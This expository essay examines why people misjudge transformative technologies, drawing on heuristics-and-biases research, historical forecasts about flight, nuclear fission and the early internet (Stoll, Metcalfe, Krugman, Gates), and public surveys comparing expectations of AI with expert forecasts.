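# Why the public underestimates transformative technology: availability, cognitive biases and the difficulty of imagining future computers

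## What it means to underestimate a technology

People often discount warnings about a transformative technology until it has arrived. Such a technology changes how most people live or work, on the scale of electricity or the internet. People discount a warning when they give it less weight, in belief or in action, than the evidence for it deserves. Psychologists and other writers have offered several explanations: people judge the future by what they can easily remember, they struggle to picture machines that nobody has built, they misjudge how fast things grow, they prefer comfortable conclusions, and they stay calm when others do. These explanations apply only if people do underestimate such technologies, that is, expect less than actually happens. For artificial intelligence (AI), that is disputed, and the answer in 2026 depends on what one measures.

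In a much-told case from nuclear physics, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had the idea in 1933 of a chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more reactions. He looked for an element that would behave this way, found none, and gave up in December 1938. Weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn had split the uranium nucleus. Szilard now thought a bomb was possible, and he asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to urge the physicist Enrico Fermi to keep the matter secret. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a retelling on the website of a book that warns about AI, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Asked what he meant, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote if they might die of it. In March 1939, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history,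 Szilard and Fermi each confirmed by experiment that uranium releases about two neutrons for every one it absorbs.

Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. So they disagreed at least as much about what to do as about what to believe. A warning can fail because people don't believe it, or because they believe it and don't act. In May 1998, seven hackers from the Boston group L0pht testified at what the National Security Archive (2019) describes as one of the first congressional hearings on cybersecurity. They told a US Senate committee that any one of the seven could take down the internet in about half an hour. The senators agreed that the country needed more protection, yet essentially the same weakness remained nearly twenty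 years later, according to ABA Journal's *'Patch and pray' remains the norm*.

### Four ways to be wrong

People can underestimate a technology in different ways. One is to misjudge what it can already do. In *Hazards of Prophecy*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) recounts that when the astronomer Simon Newcomb heard about the Wright brothers' flights, he conceded that such machines might just be possible but said they could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot.

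A person can correctly believe that a technology is possible and still underestimate how soon it will arrive, as Wilbur Wright did. In a letter of May 1900, which Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* quotes, he described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man." A year later he told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years after that. Wright admitted the mistake in a 1908 speech to the Aéro Club de France, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, and said he had avoided all predictions since.

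A person can also accept that a device works but fail to foresee how it will change society. In a talk of about 1970, Clarke repeated the story of the chief engineer of the British Post Office, who said that the Americans needed the telephone but the British did not, because they had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer saw the telephone only as a substitute for messengers. Clarke, by contrast, expected change too soon. In the same talk he described a home console with a screen, keyboard and camera, through which anyone could exchange information with anyone else and read any newspaper in the world. This was close to what was later built, but he expected it within ten years, and ultra-intelligent machines probably by 2001.

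The harm a technology will do has to be estimated separately from what it can do, because harm also depends on who uses it and with what safeguards. In *Click Here to Bring Down the Internet*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (1998) granted that the internet was fragile but compared the L0pht claim to a demolition contractor's statement that his firm could drop every bridge in the United States in a couple of days. The bridges were still standing, although the firm had the ability to destroy them. A person's expectations of benefit and harm can also differ. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a 2008 chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that he once expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it. After more study, his estimate of the benefits stayed much the same, but he became worried. A survey that finds people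 relaxed about harm from AI therefore doesn't show what they think AI can do.

### Heuristics, biases and the standard of judgment

The usual explanation for such errors comes from the heuristics-and-biases programme, research in experimental psychology that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in the 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. To judge how likely an event is, people may instead consider how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic) or how closely the event resembles the typical case (the representativeness heuristic). These shortcuts are quick and often good enough.

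A cognitive bias is an error of judgment that tends in the same direction across people and occasions, so it does not cancel out in the average as random errors do. Yudkowsky describes a study in which psychology students near the end of a year-long project predicted when they would submit their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had expected and seven more than their worst-case prediction. The same bias applied to technology would make people overestimate how fast it develops, so showing that forecasters are biased does not show that they underestimate it.

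Calling a judgment an error also requires something to measure it against. The thesis study used later events, but a single event is poor evidence about a probability. Events with a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten, so Fermi's figure could have been a fair one even though the neutrons appeared. Many judgments together provide better evidence. In one experiment that Yudkowsky reports, people answered a total of 1,000 factual questions by giving ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value. About 20 of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did.

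Hindsight bias also makes people who know an outcome think it was more predictable than it was. Yudkowsky cites an experiment based on a real lawsuit over a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Participants had to call the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76 percent thought precautions unnecessary. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57 percent found the city negligent. In a third group, which was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, 56 percent still found negligence. Anyone who reads old dismissals of the telephone or the aeroplane also knows the outcome and is prone to the same bias.

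Some forecasts are never clearly proved right or wrong. Yudkowsky once gave a 90 percent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, and later dismissed the figure as gibberish because he had no basis for such precision. Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as AI. If a forecast of human extinction came true, no one would be left to check it.

Expert opinion is available beforehand, but experts also misjudge, and with confidence. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range they thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. Expertise is also narrow, so someone who can judge a technology's present capability may not be able to judge its social impact. An engineer who knows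 exactly what a machine can do may have no special knowledge of how a hospital or a school will use it.

We can check forecasts against the rules of probability without knowing the outcome or consulting experts. One rule is that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of professional analysts rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group rated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations, and gave significantly higher probabilities because the added detail made the story more plausible, even though it made the event less likely.

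People in such studies may read the question differently from the experimenter, so Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students a bet for real money on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Students could bet on the sequence red-green-red-red-red or on the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence cannot occur without the shorter one, yet 65 percent bet on the longer one, apparently because the extra green makes it look more typical of the die. Yudkowsky concludes that no test meant to explain the conjunction fallacy away has succeeded, though he writes as a user of this research and does not present its critics' case.

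The same arithmetic applies to warnings. If seven independent misfortunes each have a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent, and people tend to underestimate it. People may therefore give too much credence to a detailed story of how AI goes wrong and too little to the vaguer claim that something will go wrong. Beliefs can also follow the rules of probability without being true. For example, it is consistent to put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at one in a million and the chance of a nuclear bomb at one in two million.

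### Bias, ignorance and reasonable doubt

People may dismiss a warning because they haven't seen the evidence, because they have judged it badly, or because they have judged it well and found it weak. These cases look alike from outside but call for different responses. Giving people the evidence helps those who haven't seen it, but may do little to correct a bias, as the drawbridge instruction showed. Reasonable doubters are waiting for better evidence and should change their minds when it comes.

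Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, often appears in lists of experts who failed to foresee a technology, because he called the idea of harnessing nuclear energy "moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* points out that he explicitly limited his claim to the means and knowledge of the day, and that Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him. Nobody knew of fission then. Even Leo Szilard, who badly wanted a chain reaction, gave up on it because he couldn't find a suitable element. Rutherford's doubt seems more like a reasonable response to the evidence than bias, though the evidence didn't justify his mockery.

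Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 percent, and within weeks he was counting neutrons in the same building as Szilard, a reasonable response to those odds. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that Fermi considered the possibility too remote to be worth investigating. Rabi made a stronger criticism of Fermi, that a 10 percent chance of a bomb already justified precautions.

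### Clarke, Amara and Yudkowsky on why forecasts fail

Clarke had tried to classify such dismissals in 1962, before most of the experiments. He called one type a failure of nerve, in which a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion. His clearest example is Professor Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that no one could shoot a projectile to the moon. Bickerton reasoned that escaping the earth takes about 15,000 calories per gramme and nitroglycerine holds less than 1,500, so the explosive could not lift even itself. His figures were sound enough, but he wrongly assumed that the fuel has to escape as well. A rocket can burn nearly all its fuel close to the ground and pass the energy to a small payload.

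In a failure of imagination, by contrast, the forecaster handles the known facts correctly but does not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that no one could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Astronomers later did so by analyzing starlight with the spectroscope. Clarke thought this failure less blameworthy. It is close to ignorance, but the forecaster is also overconfident.

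Clarke's categories are useful, but his own examples don't fit them neatly. He attributed Newcomb's failure to a lack of nerve while admitting that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics, which makes it ignorance. Newcomb had also hedged, opening *Is the Airship Coming?* by making the answer depend on discoveries still to come. Clarke later used the telephone story as an example of a failure of imagination, but it involved no undiscovered fact. The engineer knew about the telephone and could not picture a society organised around it. The scheme also has no place for doubters who were right, because Clarke collected only dismissals that events had refuted. He said he did not know whether anyone had studied why people declare things impossible, and thought the subject suitable for psychologists.

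Another much-quoted idea is named after Roy Amara, who long headed the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Amara held that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, could not establish when or where Amara said this, though colleagues suggested the 1960s or 1970s. The saying is about social impact, and if it is right, the same people will err in both directions.

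Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of the saying, attributes both errors to forecasters focusing on the device instead of the economy around it. They expect too much in the short run because they overlook obstacles such as purchasing rules, training, incompatible systems and departments with different priorities. They expect too little in the long run because they overlook how changes build on each other once people have overcome those obstacles. Compressed digital music worked well by the time of Napster, the early file-sharing service, but there were no licences or payment systems for it. Someone watching the lawsuits and falling revenues could reasonably have concluded that the technology was overrated. Two decades later, streaming had reorganised how people make, sell and find music.

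The mechanism is plausible, but the saying is hard to test because it doesn't specify when the short run ends. A believer can count any disappointment as evidence for the first half and any surprise as evidence for the second. The column also blames technologists, who are a small part of the public and more easily excited than most.

In a chapter drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky argued that people estimate global risks with the same biases that make them misjudge thesis deadlines and dice. High stakes do not remove these errors, which have persisted even when experimenters offered participants as much as three months' salary. Some errors may be worse when people judge catastrophic risks, because nobody remembers a human extinction. Anyone who assesses such risks should therefore know the biases as well as the physics or biology. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no experimental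 literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed, so applying the laboratory findings to catastrophe is an extrapolation. He also warned that films and vivid scenarios can make people overestimate a danger.

Yudkowsky was wary of how readers would use the chapter. Every true idea that makes a person uncomfortable, he wrote, will seem to fit at least one psychological error, so people can always dismiss an opponent as "overconfident" or "biased". He cited experiments in which politically knowledgeable students were more prone to slanted reasoning than others because they knew more facts they could use against arguments they disliked. A reader who learns the list of biases and applies it only to other people will change his own mind more slowly than before. Yudkowsky's rule was to refute factual errors first and, if there are none, to ask why the psychology matters. In January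 1939 the disputed fact was the number of neutrons that uranium gives off, which could not be determined by studying Fermi's temperament.

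## How the early internet was judged before it spread

The early internet is often cited as a technology that people failed to take seriously, usually with quotations from two or three columnists who got it wrong. Surveys are a better place to start, because a few quotations can't show what most people believed.

### What people did online, 1995 to 1999

The most detailed early survey is *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations* (1995), a study of 4,005 people by the Times Mirror Center, now the Pew Research Center. The number of people subscribing to online services such as America Online had more than doubled since the winter of 1994, from 5 million to nearly 12 million. Even so, only about one in seven Americans went online, and only 3 percent had ever used the World Wide Web, the system of linked pages that most people now call "the internet".

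Those who did go online mostly sent e-mail. Some 53 percent used it at least once a week, while 30 percent read news online that often and 8 percent had bought something online in the past month. Of the weekly news readers, 87 percent said they relied on newspapers and television as much as before. Only 32 percent of users said they would miss going online "a lot" if they could no longer do it. By comparison, 63 percent of computer users said this about their computers, 58 percent of newspaper readers about newspapers and 54 percent of cable subscribers about cable. Even CD-ROM drives scored higher than going online, at 40 percent, so someone reading these results in 1995 could reasonably have expected the CD-ROM to have the better future.

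But e-mail was already changing habits. Of the people who used it for personal reasons, 59 percent said it put them in touch with family and friends more often. People were indifferent to everything else online partly because the product was poor. Of online users with faster modems, 53 percent had tried the Web, against about 20 percent of all online users, and people with a direct internet connection found it harder to do without than customers of the commercial services did. Keen users may have bought better equipment, though, so this doesn't prove that speed increased their interest.

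The product then changed within months. In October 1996 the Pew Research Center (1996) interviewed 1,003 online users and found that 73 percent had used the Web, up from 21 percent sixteen months earlier. About 23 percent of American adults used the internet in 1996, and 41 percent did by the winter of 1998–99, according to CBS News' *Who's On The Internet?*, a report on a later Pew poll. The new users were less affluent and less skilled with computers than the first ones, and the news they looked for most often was the weather. Nielsen, the audience-research company, counted differently and got lower figures, 10 percent in August 1995 and 17 percent the following spring for the United States and Canada, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Net May Snare Us All*. Critics thought the first figure was too high, and if they were right, the real rise was steeper.

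The surveys show that most Americans had no experience of the Web when the famous sceptics wrote about it, and that most of those online would not have missed it much. But none of these answers is a forecast, so they don't show that the public expected little of the internet. A person who would hardly have missed CompuServe in 1995 may still have expected the internet to change the world, or may never have thought about it.

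### Four thousand predictions

To learn what people expected of the internet, we have to rely on what they published, and we risk picking only the funniest errors. The best protection against this is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which holds more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, the idea came from a 1983 book in which the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his students collected early forecasts about the telephone. The Elon University team listed 200 well-known internet figures, searched books, newspapers and magazines for eight months, and kept every prediction they found.

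The researchers did not mark the predictions right or wrong, so the collection doesn't show how often they were correct. It also includes only people who had views on the internet and got them published, and prolific authors such as Bill Gates of Microsoft and Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab are overrepresented. Still, the researchers had read millions of words from the period, and they call it the internet's "awe" stage. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the experts of the day dismissed the internet. The sceptics whom people now quote were arguing against more vocal enthusiasts.

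Enthusiasts made mistakes too. A list of failed predictions in the New Statesman (2016) includes one by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, who in 1995 looked forward to the day when his daughter would find a rolled-up colour screen in her cereal packet. Other forecasters foresaw how people would use networks but expected them to use different technology. In 1982 the Institute for the Future, which Roy Amara headed, published a report on teletext and videotex, two systems for showing pages of information on a television screen. The Pew Research Center finds it impressive how much the report got right about networked life, though it assumed that these two systems, now nearly forgotten, would be in general use by 2000.

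### Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman

Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had tracked down a hacker, had been online for two decades when he attacked the internet's promoters in Newsweek in February 1995. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints the article with an introduction in which Stoll is wrongly credited with predicting that the internet would die after 1996. He was disputing promises that shops, offices and classrooms would move onto the network and that government would become more democratic.

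Stoll argued from experience. When he looked up the date of the Battle of Trafalgar on the Web, he spent 15 minutes sorting through a schoolchild's biography, a broken computer game and a picture of a London monument. A candidate for county executive in a rich suburb of New York had put all his position papers online, and fewer than 30 voters had looked at them. There was no safe way to send money. Stoll wrote that his local shopping mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. These observations were fair, and the Times Mirror figures support the one about shopping. But he mistakenly treated faults that engineers could repair as permanent. Better search engines, secure payment and lighter screens removed most of his objections within about 15 years. His arguments about what people want from each other were stronger, such as his doubt that software could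 replace a good teacher.

Robert Metcalfe had invented Ethernet, the standard way of linking computers in an office, and founded the networking company 3Com. In December 1995 he wrote in his InfoWorld column that nearly everyone's predictions for 1996 depended on the internet's continued exponential growth. He predicted instead that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse," as quoted by Elon University.

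He gave several reasons. He thought the internet's basic protocols coped badly with overload, and that providers could not finance the capacity that growth required because they charged customers a flat rate regardless of use. He expected companies to fill their Web pages with product literature and get no visitors. He also predicted, in a passage that Elon University also records, that a series of security breaches would drive serious users away.

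Unlike most pundits, Metcalfe accepted a clear test of his prediction. The catastrophe would be a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours. In *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997), an April message to the engineers who run American networks, he admitted that none had occurred in 1996. Users had lost 118 million hours in the worst outage, at America Online in August, about an eighth of a gigalapse. He had promised to eat the column if he was wrong. Reuters' *Sage who warned of Net's collapse eats his words* (1997) describes how he offered a conference audience a cake iced to look like the column, and how they booed until he put the real one through a blender and drank it. He added that everyone had been lucky, and he stood by his demand that providers cooperate more. Later, in Hong Kong, he told the South China Morning Post (*Ethernet pioneer admits to gigalapse*)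 that he had predicted the internet would slow down and occasionally break down, a much safer claim than his original prediction.

In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (June 1998), the economist Paul Krugman revisited *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurist Herman Kahn listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. By Krugman's count, only about a third had arrived. Kahn had also expected a 30-hour working week and 13 weeks of holiday. Krugman could not think of one important technology since 1967 that Kahn had missed, so all the errors came from expecting too much progress. He added that faster computers had not become correspondingly more useful, since word processing had barely improved in ten years. He also put information technology's share of American jobs at 3 or 4 percent at most.

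At the end of the article, Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically, and that by 2005 or so it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. His reason was a flaw in Metcalfe's law, which concerns the number of possible connections in a network. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 people make 45 pairs and 100 people make 4,950. Enthusiasts inferred that a network's value grows with the square of its size, but Krugman objected that most people have nothing to say to each other.

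Krugman's objection is a good criticism of Metcalfe's law but a weak reason to doubt the internet. People join a network if a few of its members are worth reaching, and one popular website can serve millions of people who never communicate with each other. Krugman's own evidence should also have made him more cautious. The one-third of Kahn's predictions that had come true were mainly in information processing, which includes the internet. Looking only at that field would have led to the opposite conclusion.

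Krugman may have chosen the fax machine to tease his opponents, since, according to strategy+business, it was their favourite example of a network that gains value as it grows. In May 2000 the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned the comparison on a mailing list, remarking that Cisco, which makes network equipment, was surely worth more on the stock market than the entire fax industry. In *RE: Krugman critiques Dow 36K*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) partly defended Krugman, arguing that he might still be closer to the truth than his opponents on a logarithmic scale. To take invented numbers, if the internet's real impact was 100 times that of the fax and an enthusiast expected 100,000 times, Krugman was wrong by two powers of ten and the enthusiast by three. Hanson added that being less wrong did not make Krugman right.

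Krugman later misremembered where the quotation came from. When the fact-checking site Snopes asked him about it, he said he must have written the article hastily, had been trying to be provocative, and "got it wrong".

The table scores the three men's main claims. A claim counts as "early" if it was inaccurate or only slightly true at the time but came true later.

| Who | Claim | Score | What happened |
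|---|---|---|---|
| Stoll | People won't buy books and newspapers over the internet | Wrong | Both became ordinary purchases |
| Stoll | No online database will replace the daily newspaper | Wrong | Most readers moved to screens, and many papers closed |
| Stoll | Shops will not become obsolete | Right | Most retail sales still take place in shops |
| Stoll | Online talk means harassment, anonymous threats and unfiltered data | Early | A nuisance on small bulletin boards became a public problem |
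| Metcalfe | The internet will collapse in 1996 | Wrong | The worst outage fell far short of his own test |
| Metcalfe | Flat-rate pricing can't pay for growth | Wrong | Providers kept flat rates and added capacity |
| Metcalfe | Security breaches will drive serious users away | Wrong | Breaches multiplied, and the users stayed |
| Krugman | The internet's growth will slow drastically | Wrong | Use kept rising for years |
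| Krugman | Its economic impact will not exceed the fax machine's by 2005 | Wrong | It exceeded it many times over |
| Krugman | Inflation could easily top 4 percent in 1999 | Wrong | It stayed below that |
| Krugman | Raw materials will run short within 20 years | Right | Prices rose sharply in the 2000s |

The verdicts on Krugman's last two predictions agree with those of the economist David Henderson, who looked back at the article in Econlib (2010). Stoll underestimated how quickly engineers would improve the internet, Metcalfe how well it would hold up, and Krugman how much it would matter to the economy. Only Krugman reasoned from a general record of forecasts. All three had the information available to others, and two knew the internet's technology or daily use far better than their readers did.

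### Gates and Bowie

On 26 May 1995, three months after Stoll's article, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's executives a long memo titled *The Internet Tidal Wave*. Gates (1995) called the internet the most important development since IBM's personal computer of 1981. He admitted that he had reached this view in stages and that others in the company had been working on the internet for a year. He was not writing to impress customers, since the memo became public only through the later antitrust case against Microsoft.

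Gates started from many of the facts that troubled the sceptics. Metcalfe expected flat-rate pricing to leave the network short of money, but Gates thought it would encourage heavy use because extra use was practically free. He knew that the internet could not guarantee a steady flow of data and that video calls were jerky, but he expected faster lines and better software to fix this. Stoll had failed to find the date of a battle online, while Gates was struck that he could find information more easily on the Web than on Microsoft's internal network. Gates also described how more users attract more content, which attracts more users, a loop that neither Stoll nor Krugman considered.

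Like the videotex forecasters in 1982, Gates judged the size of the change better than its form. He was right that nearly every personal computer would connect to the internet and that cheap communication would reach most businesses and homes, but his technical predictions were less accurate. He expected an explosion in the use of ISDN, a digital telephone line that other kinds of connection soon overtook. He also expected people to shop in three-dimensional virtual reality, which never became the usual way to buy things. He called it a "scary possibility" that someone might build a device cheaper than a PC and just powerful enough to browse the Web, and companies later did.

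By 1999 so many people were online that sceptics had moved from predicting the internet's failure to questioning how much it would change. That year the musician David Bowie told the BBC's Jeremy Paxman that its effects on society, good and bad, would be "unimaginable". In the transcript published by Gizmodo, Paxman replies that some of the claims for the internet are hugely exaggerated and that it is simply a different delivery system. Bowie answered with a joke about the outrageous prophecy that every town in America would one day have a telephone. He argued that society had been fragmenting since the 1970s, that people no longer shared a single set of known truths, and that the internet would take this further by removing the distance between artists and their audience.

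Bowie was largely right about the fragments and the audience, but hardly any outcome could have refuted his prediction of "unimaginable" effects. TidBITS's *David Bowie's 1999 Insights into the Internet* (2020) points out that he had launched his own internet provider the year before. Gates and Bowie both had a financial stake in the internet, which may have biased them towards it but also gave them a reason to look at it closely. Paxman had a point about exaggeration, since internet stocks crashed in 2000.

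### The boom and the crash

In August 1995 Netscape, which made the leading web browser, first sold shares to the public. It priced them at $28, and according to Elon University they opened at $70. Over the next five years investors put money into hundreds of internet companies, many of which had never made a profit. The Nasdaq index, which includes most large technology shares, peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002.

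Some people foresaw this, and Krugman was among those who doubted the boom. His criticism of *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book that predicted share prices would more than triple within a few years, had started the mailing-list discussion in which Bostrom mocked his fax prediction. The Dow Jones index first reached 36,000 in 2021. Krugman was therefore badly wrong about the internet's importance but right about share prices, which also depend on profits and timing.

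In March 2001 a commentator on the technology site Slashdot discussed Newsweek columnist Robert Samuelson's verdict that the internet was a great giveaway but not yet a great business. Online sales were still a tiny fraction of retail sales. The commentator also described an obstacle unrelated to technology. In 1997 Texas optometrists had successfully lobbied for a law requiring out-of-state sellers to have an original, hand-signed prescription before mailing contact lenses to a customer. The law slowed web orders, which made up half of one large supplier's sales. Delays like this make people expect too much of a technology in the short run, according to the economic reading of Amara's saying.

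The number of people using the internet kept growing while the shares fell, so the crash did not prove the sceptics of 1995 right. But it does show that not everyone underestimated the internet, because in 1999 many investors expected far more revenue, far sooner, than the companies could earn.

### Warnings about security

People judged the early internet on its dangers as well as its usefulness, and Metcalfe warned of the dangers early and accurately. In December 1973 he circulated a short memo, RFC 602, among users of the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew. He warned that people chose easily guessed passwords, that dial-in telephone numbers had spread too widely, and that some people enjoyed breaking into other people's systems. Two high-school students in Los Angeles had already obtained a password that gave them control of one machine.

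In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. The usual rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. It exploited faults in widely used software and guessed passwords, a weakness Metcalfe's memo had warned about fifteen years earlier. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency set up the first emergency team for such incidents. Ten years later the L0pht hackers gave the Senate their warning, and the senators accepted it.

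In these cases people believed the warnings, which they had little reason to doubt, but did not act on them. At first this did little harm. In 1973 the ARPANET had a few dozen sites, mostly run by researchers who knew one another, and a break-in was a nuisance. The same habits became dangerous as the network grew, but no single event forced anyone to reconsider them. Each site also had to pay for its own precautions, while much of the benefit went to others.

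People have overestimated the danger as well. In late 2004 the Pew project and Elon University surveyed 1,286 technology experts, including Metcalfe, and two thirds expected at least one devastating attack on the network or the country's power grid within ten years. *Predictions Ten Years Later*, an article on the telecommunications blog POTs and PANs, reported some dramatic thefts of credit-card numbers and other data, but no devastating attack.

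Experts expected too much sudden destruction and too little gradual harm. Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020), a review of expert forecasts from 2005 to 2011, concludes that forecasters vastly underappreciated the internet's effects on people's intelligence and emotional condition. Stoll had complained in 1995 that computers isolate people from one another, but that paragraph of his article is rarely quoted. This pattern rests on only two sets of forecasts, which are too few to establish a general rule.

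### How far the comparison with AI holds

Fortune's *By invoking the legendary 1995 tidal wave memo Microsoft boss Satya Nadella* (2023) reports that Nadella invoked Gates's memo that year as Microsoft staked its future on AI. Comparing AI with the internet makes AI look promising from the outset, because the internet succeeded. People rarely compare a new technology with videotex or the CD-ROM, which also had believers.

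Generative AI has spread faster than the internet did. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that almost 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. They put internet use at about 20 percent two years after the network opened to commercial traffic. Much of the difference comes from equipment. In 1995 only 36 percent of American households had a computer, and people without one had to buy it, add a modem and pay for a subscription to get online, whereas new users of AI could use phones they already owned. Faster adoption is therefore weak evidence that people today are quicker to see what a technology will become.

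Far more people now have first-hand experience of AI to judge from, but the Times Mirror survey gives some reason for caution about that experience. Users in 1995 knew online services well, and most would hardly have missed them, but the Web was about to replace those services. Similarly, people who tried an AI system once and found it poor may be right about a product that has since changed.

Warnings about AI also come from different people than warnings about the early internet did. In the 1990s, the people selling the internet mostly promised benefits, while engineers and hackers warned about security, and journalists and academics doubted its usefulness. Some of the people selling AI warn of catastrophe themselves. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People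 usually give extra weight to a warning that could hurt the speaker's own business, but such a warning can also advertise the product's power, so listeners have to look at the evidence behind it. The nearest parallel from the internet's early years is Metcalfe, who had both knowledge and standing as an inventor of the technology. He predicted that the internet would collapse, and the network engineers who laughed at the prediction were right.

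The early internet and AI differ most in what could go wrong. Even Metcalfe's gigalapse, a billion lost hours, would have ended when engineers got the network running again. After the Morris worm, they cleaned the machines, repaired the software and set up a team to handle the next attack. Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as fraud or lost jobs, would also leave time for repair, so the history of the internet is a useful guide to them. It offers no comparable case for the warning that AI could cause human extinction, because no one in the 1990s seriously claimed that an internet failure would kill everyone.

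## What the public expects of AI, compared with experts and with events

The American surveys of the 1990s rarely asked people what they expected of the internet. Researchers have since asked people what they expect of AI, and the answers vary with the question.

### What AI can do now

For his doctoral thesis in business administration, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) surveyed 213 Americans in September 2017. He asked them in what year computers or robots would be able to do, or had already done, each of twelve tasks. He recruited the participants through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs and paid them 30 cents each.

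Computers had already done four of the tasks. The median predicted date was 2020 for beating a person at matching images, beating a professional at poker and scanning legal documents for errors, and 2030 for identifying types of cancer. For each task, between 5 and 15 percent of respondents said that computers would never do it. Respondents did not overestimate computers on four tasks that no computer had done, such as organising a fundraiser or founding a religion. The median answers for those ranged from 2030 to "never".

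Most of these errors were small, though. The program Libratus had beaten four poker professionals only that year, so someone who answered 2020 was three years off and may simply have missed the news, which requires no bias. The item on identifying cancer had the largest error, but it is also the weakest item. Meikle's evidence that computers could identify cancer was a television report that IBM's Watson had proposed the same treatments as doctors in 99 percent of cases, but proposing treatments is a different task. A respondent who wanted proof from ordinary hospitals could also fairly have chosen a later year.

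Meikle's respondents answered five years before ChatGPT was released. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,122 US citizens in August 2025 how AI now compared with professionals at various kinds of work. On translation, 42 percent said AI was better and 22 percent said it was worse. On creating software, respondents split almost evenly, 29 percent to 27. More people said AI was worse than said it was better at diagnosing illness (43 percent to 20), driving (54 to 16) and therapy (58 to 11).

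Nobody can mark these answers as Meikle marked his. It is clear whether a program has won a poker tournament, but whether AI translates better than professionals depends on the language, the text and the translator. YouGov's July poll, *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* (2026), has the same problem. In it, 44 percent said AI was better than humans at questions that need factual knowledge, and 18 percent said it was worse. For complex reasoning the figures were 33 and 28 percent, and for creativity 25 and 37. A respondent who compared AI with an average adult and one who compared it with the best mathematician alive could give opposite answers and both be right. Frequent users rated AI higher than other people did, perhaps because they had seen more of it, or because people who are impressed by AI use it more.

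In the 2025 poll, 42 percent said they could always or usually tell an AI-made video from a real one, and 33 percent said the same of text. These beliefs could be tested, but YouGov did not show respondents any videos, so we don't know how many were right. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing friendship with a chatbot*, which reports on a June 2026 survey, 23 percent of workers said AI definitely or probably could do their own job as well as they did, but 29 percent said so of most other people's jobs. Either figure could be too low or too high, but they can't both be accurate unless the workers who answered have unusual jobs.

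The public of 2025 and 2026 therefore looks divided about what AI can do, where the public of 2017 looked a few years behind.

### When human-level AI will arrive

Meikle also predicted that the public would expect AI to progress more slowly than experts did, but he was wrong. He asked 388 Americans questions that earlier researchers had asked AI experts. In one, respondents gave the years by which they thought there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The public's median answers were 2021, 2040 and 2055, and the experts' were 2022, 2045 and 2075. The public also gave a computer an even chance by 2030 of passing an hour-long Turing test, in which it has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. The experts gave it an even chance by 2040.

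The comparison is rough. The expert estimates for the Turing test came from 21 people at a conference in 2009, and those for human-level AI came from a survey published in 2014, which 170 of 550 experts answered. AI had improved a good deal by the time Meikle's respondents answered, and the experts might also have named earlier dates if asked again. Meikle did not have the experts' individual answers, so he could not test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. His results are weak evidence that the public expected human-level AI sooner than experts did, and they do not support the idea that the public expected it later.

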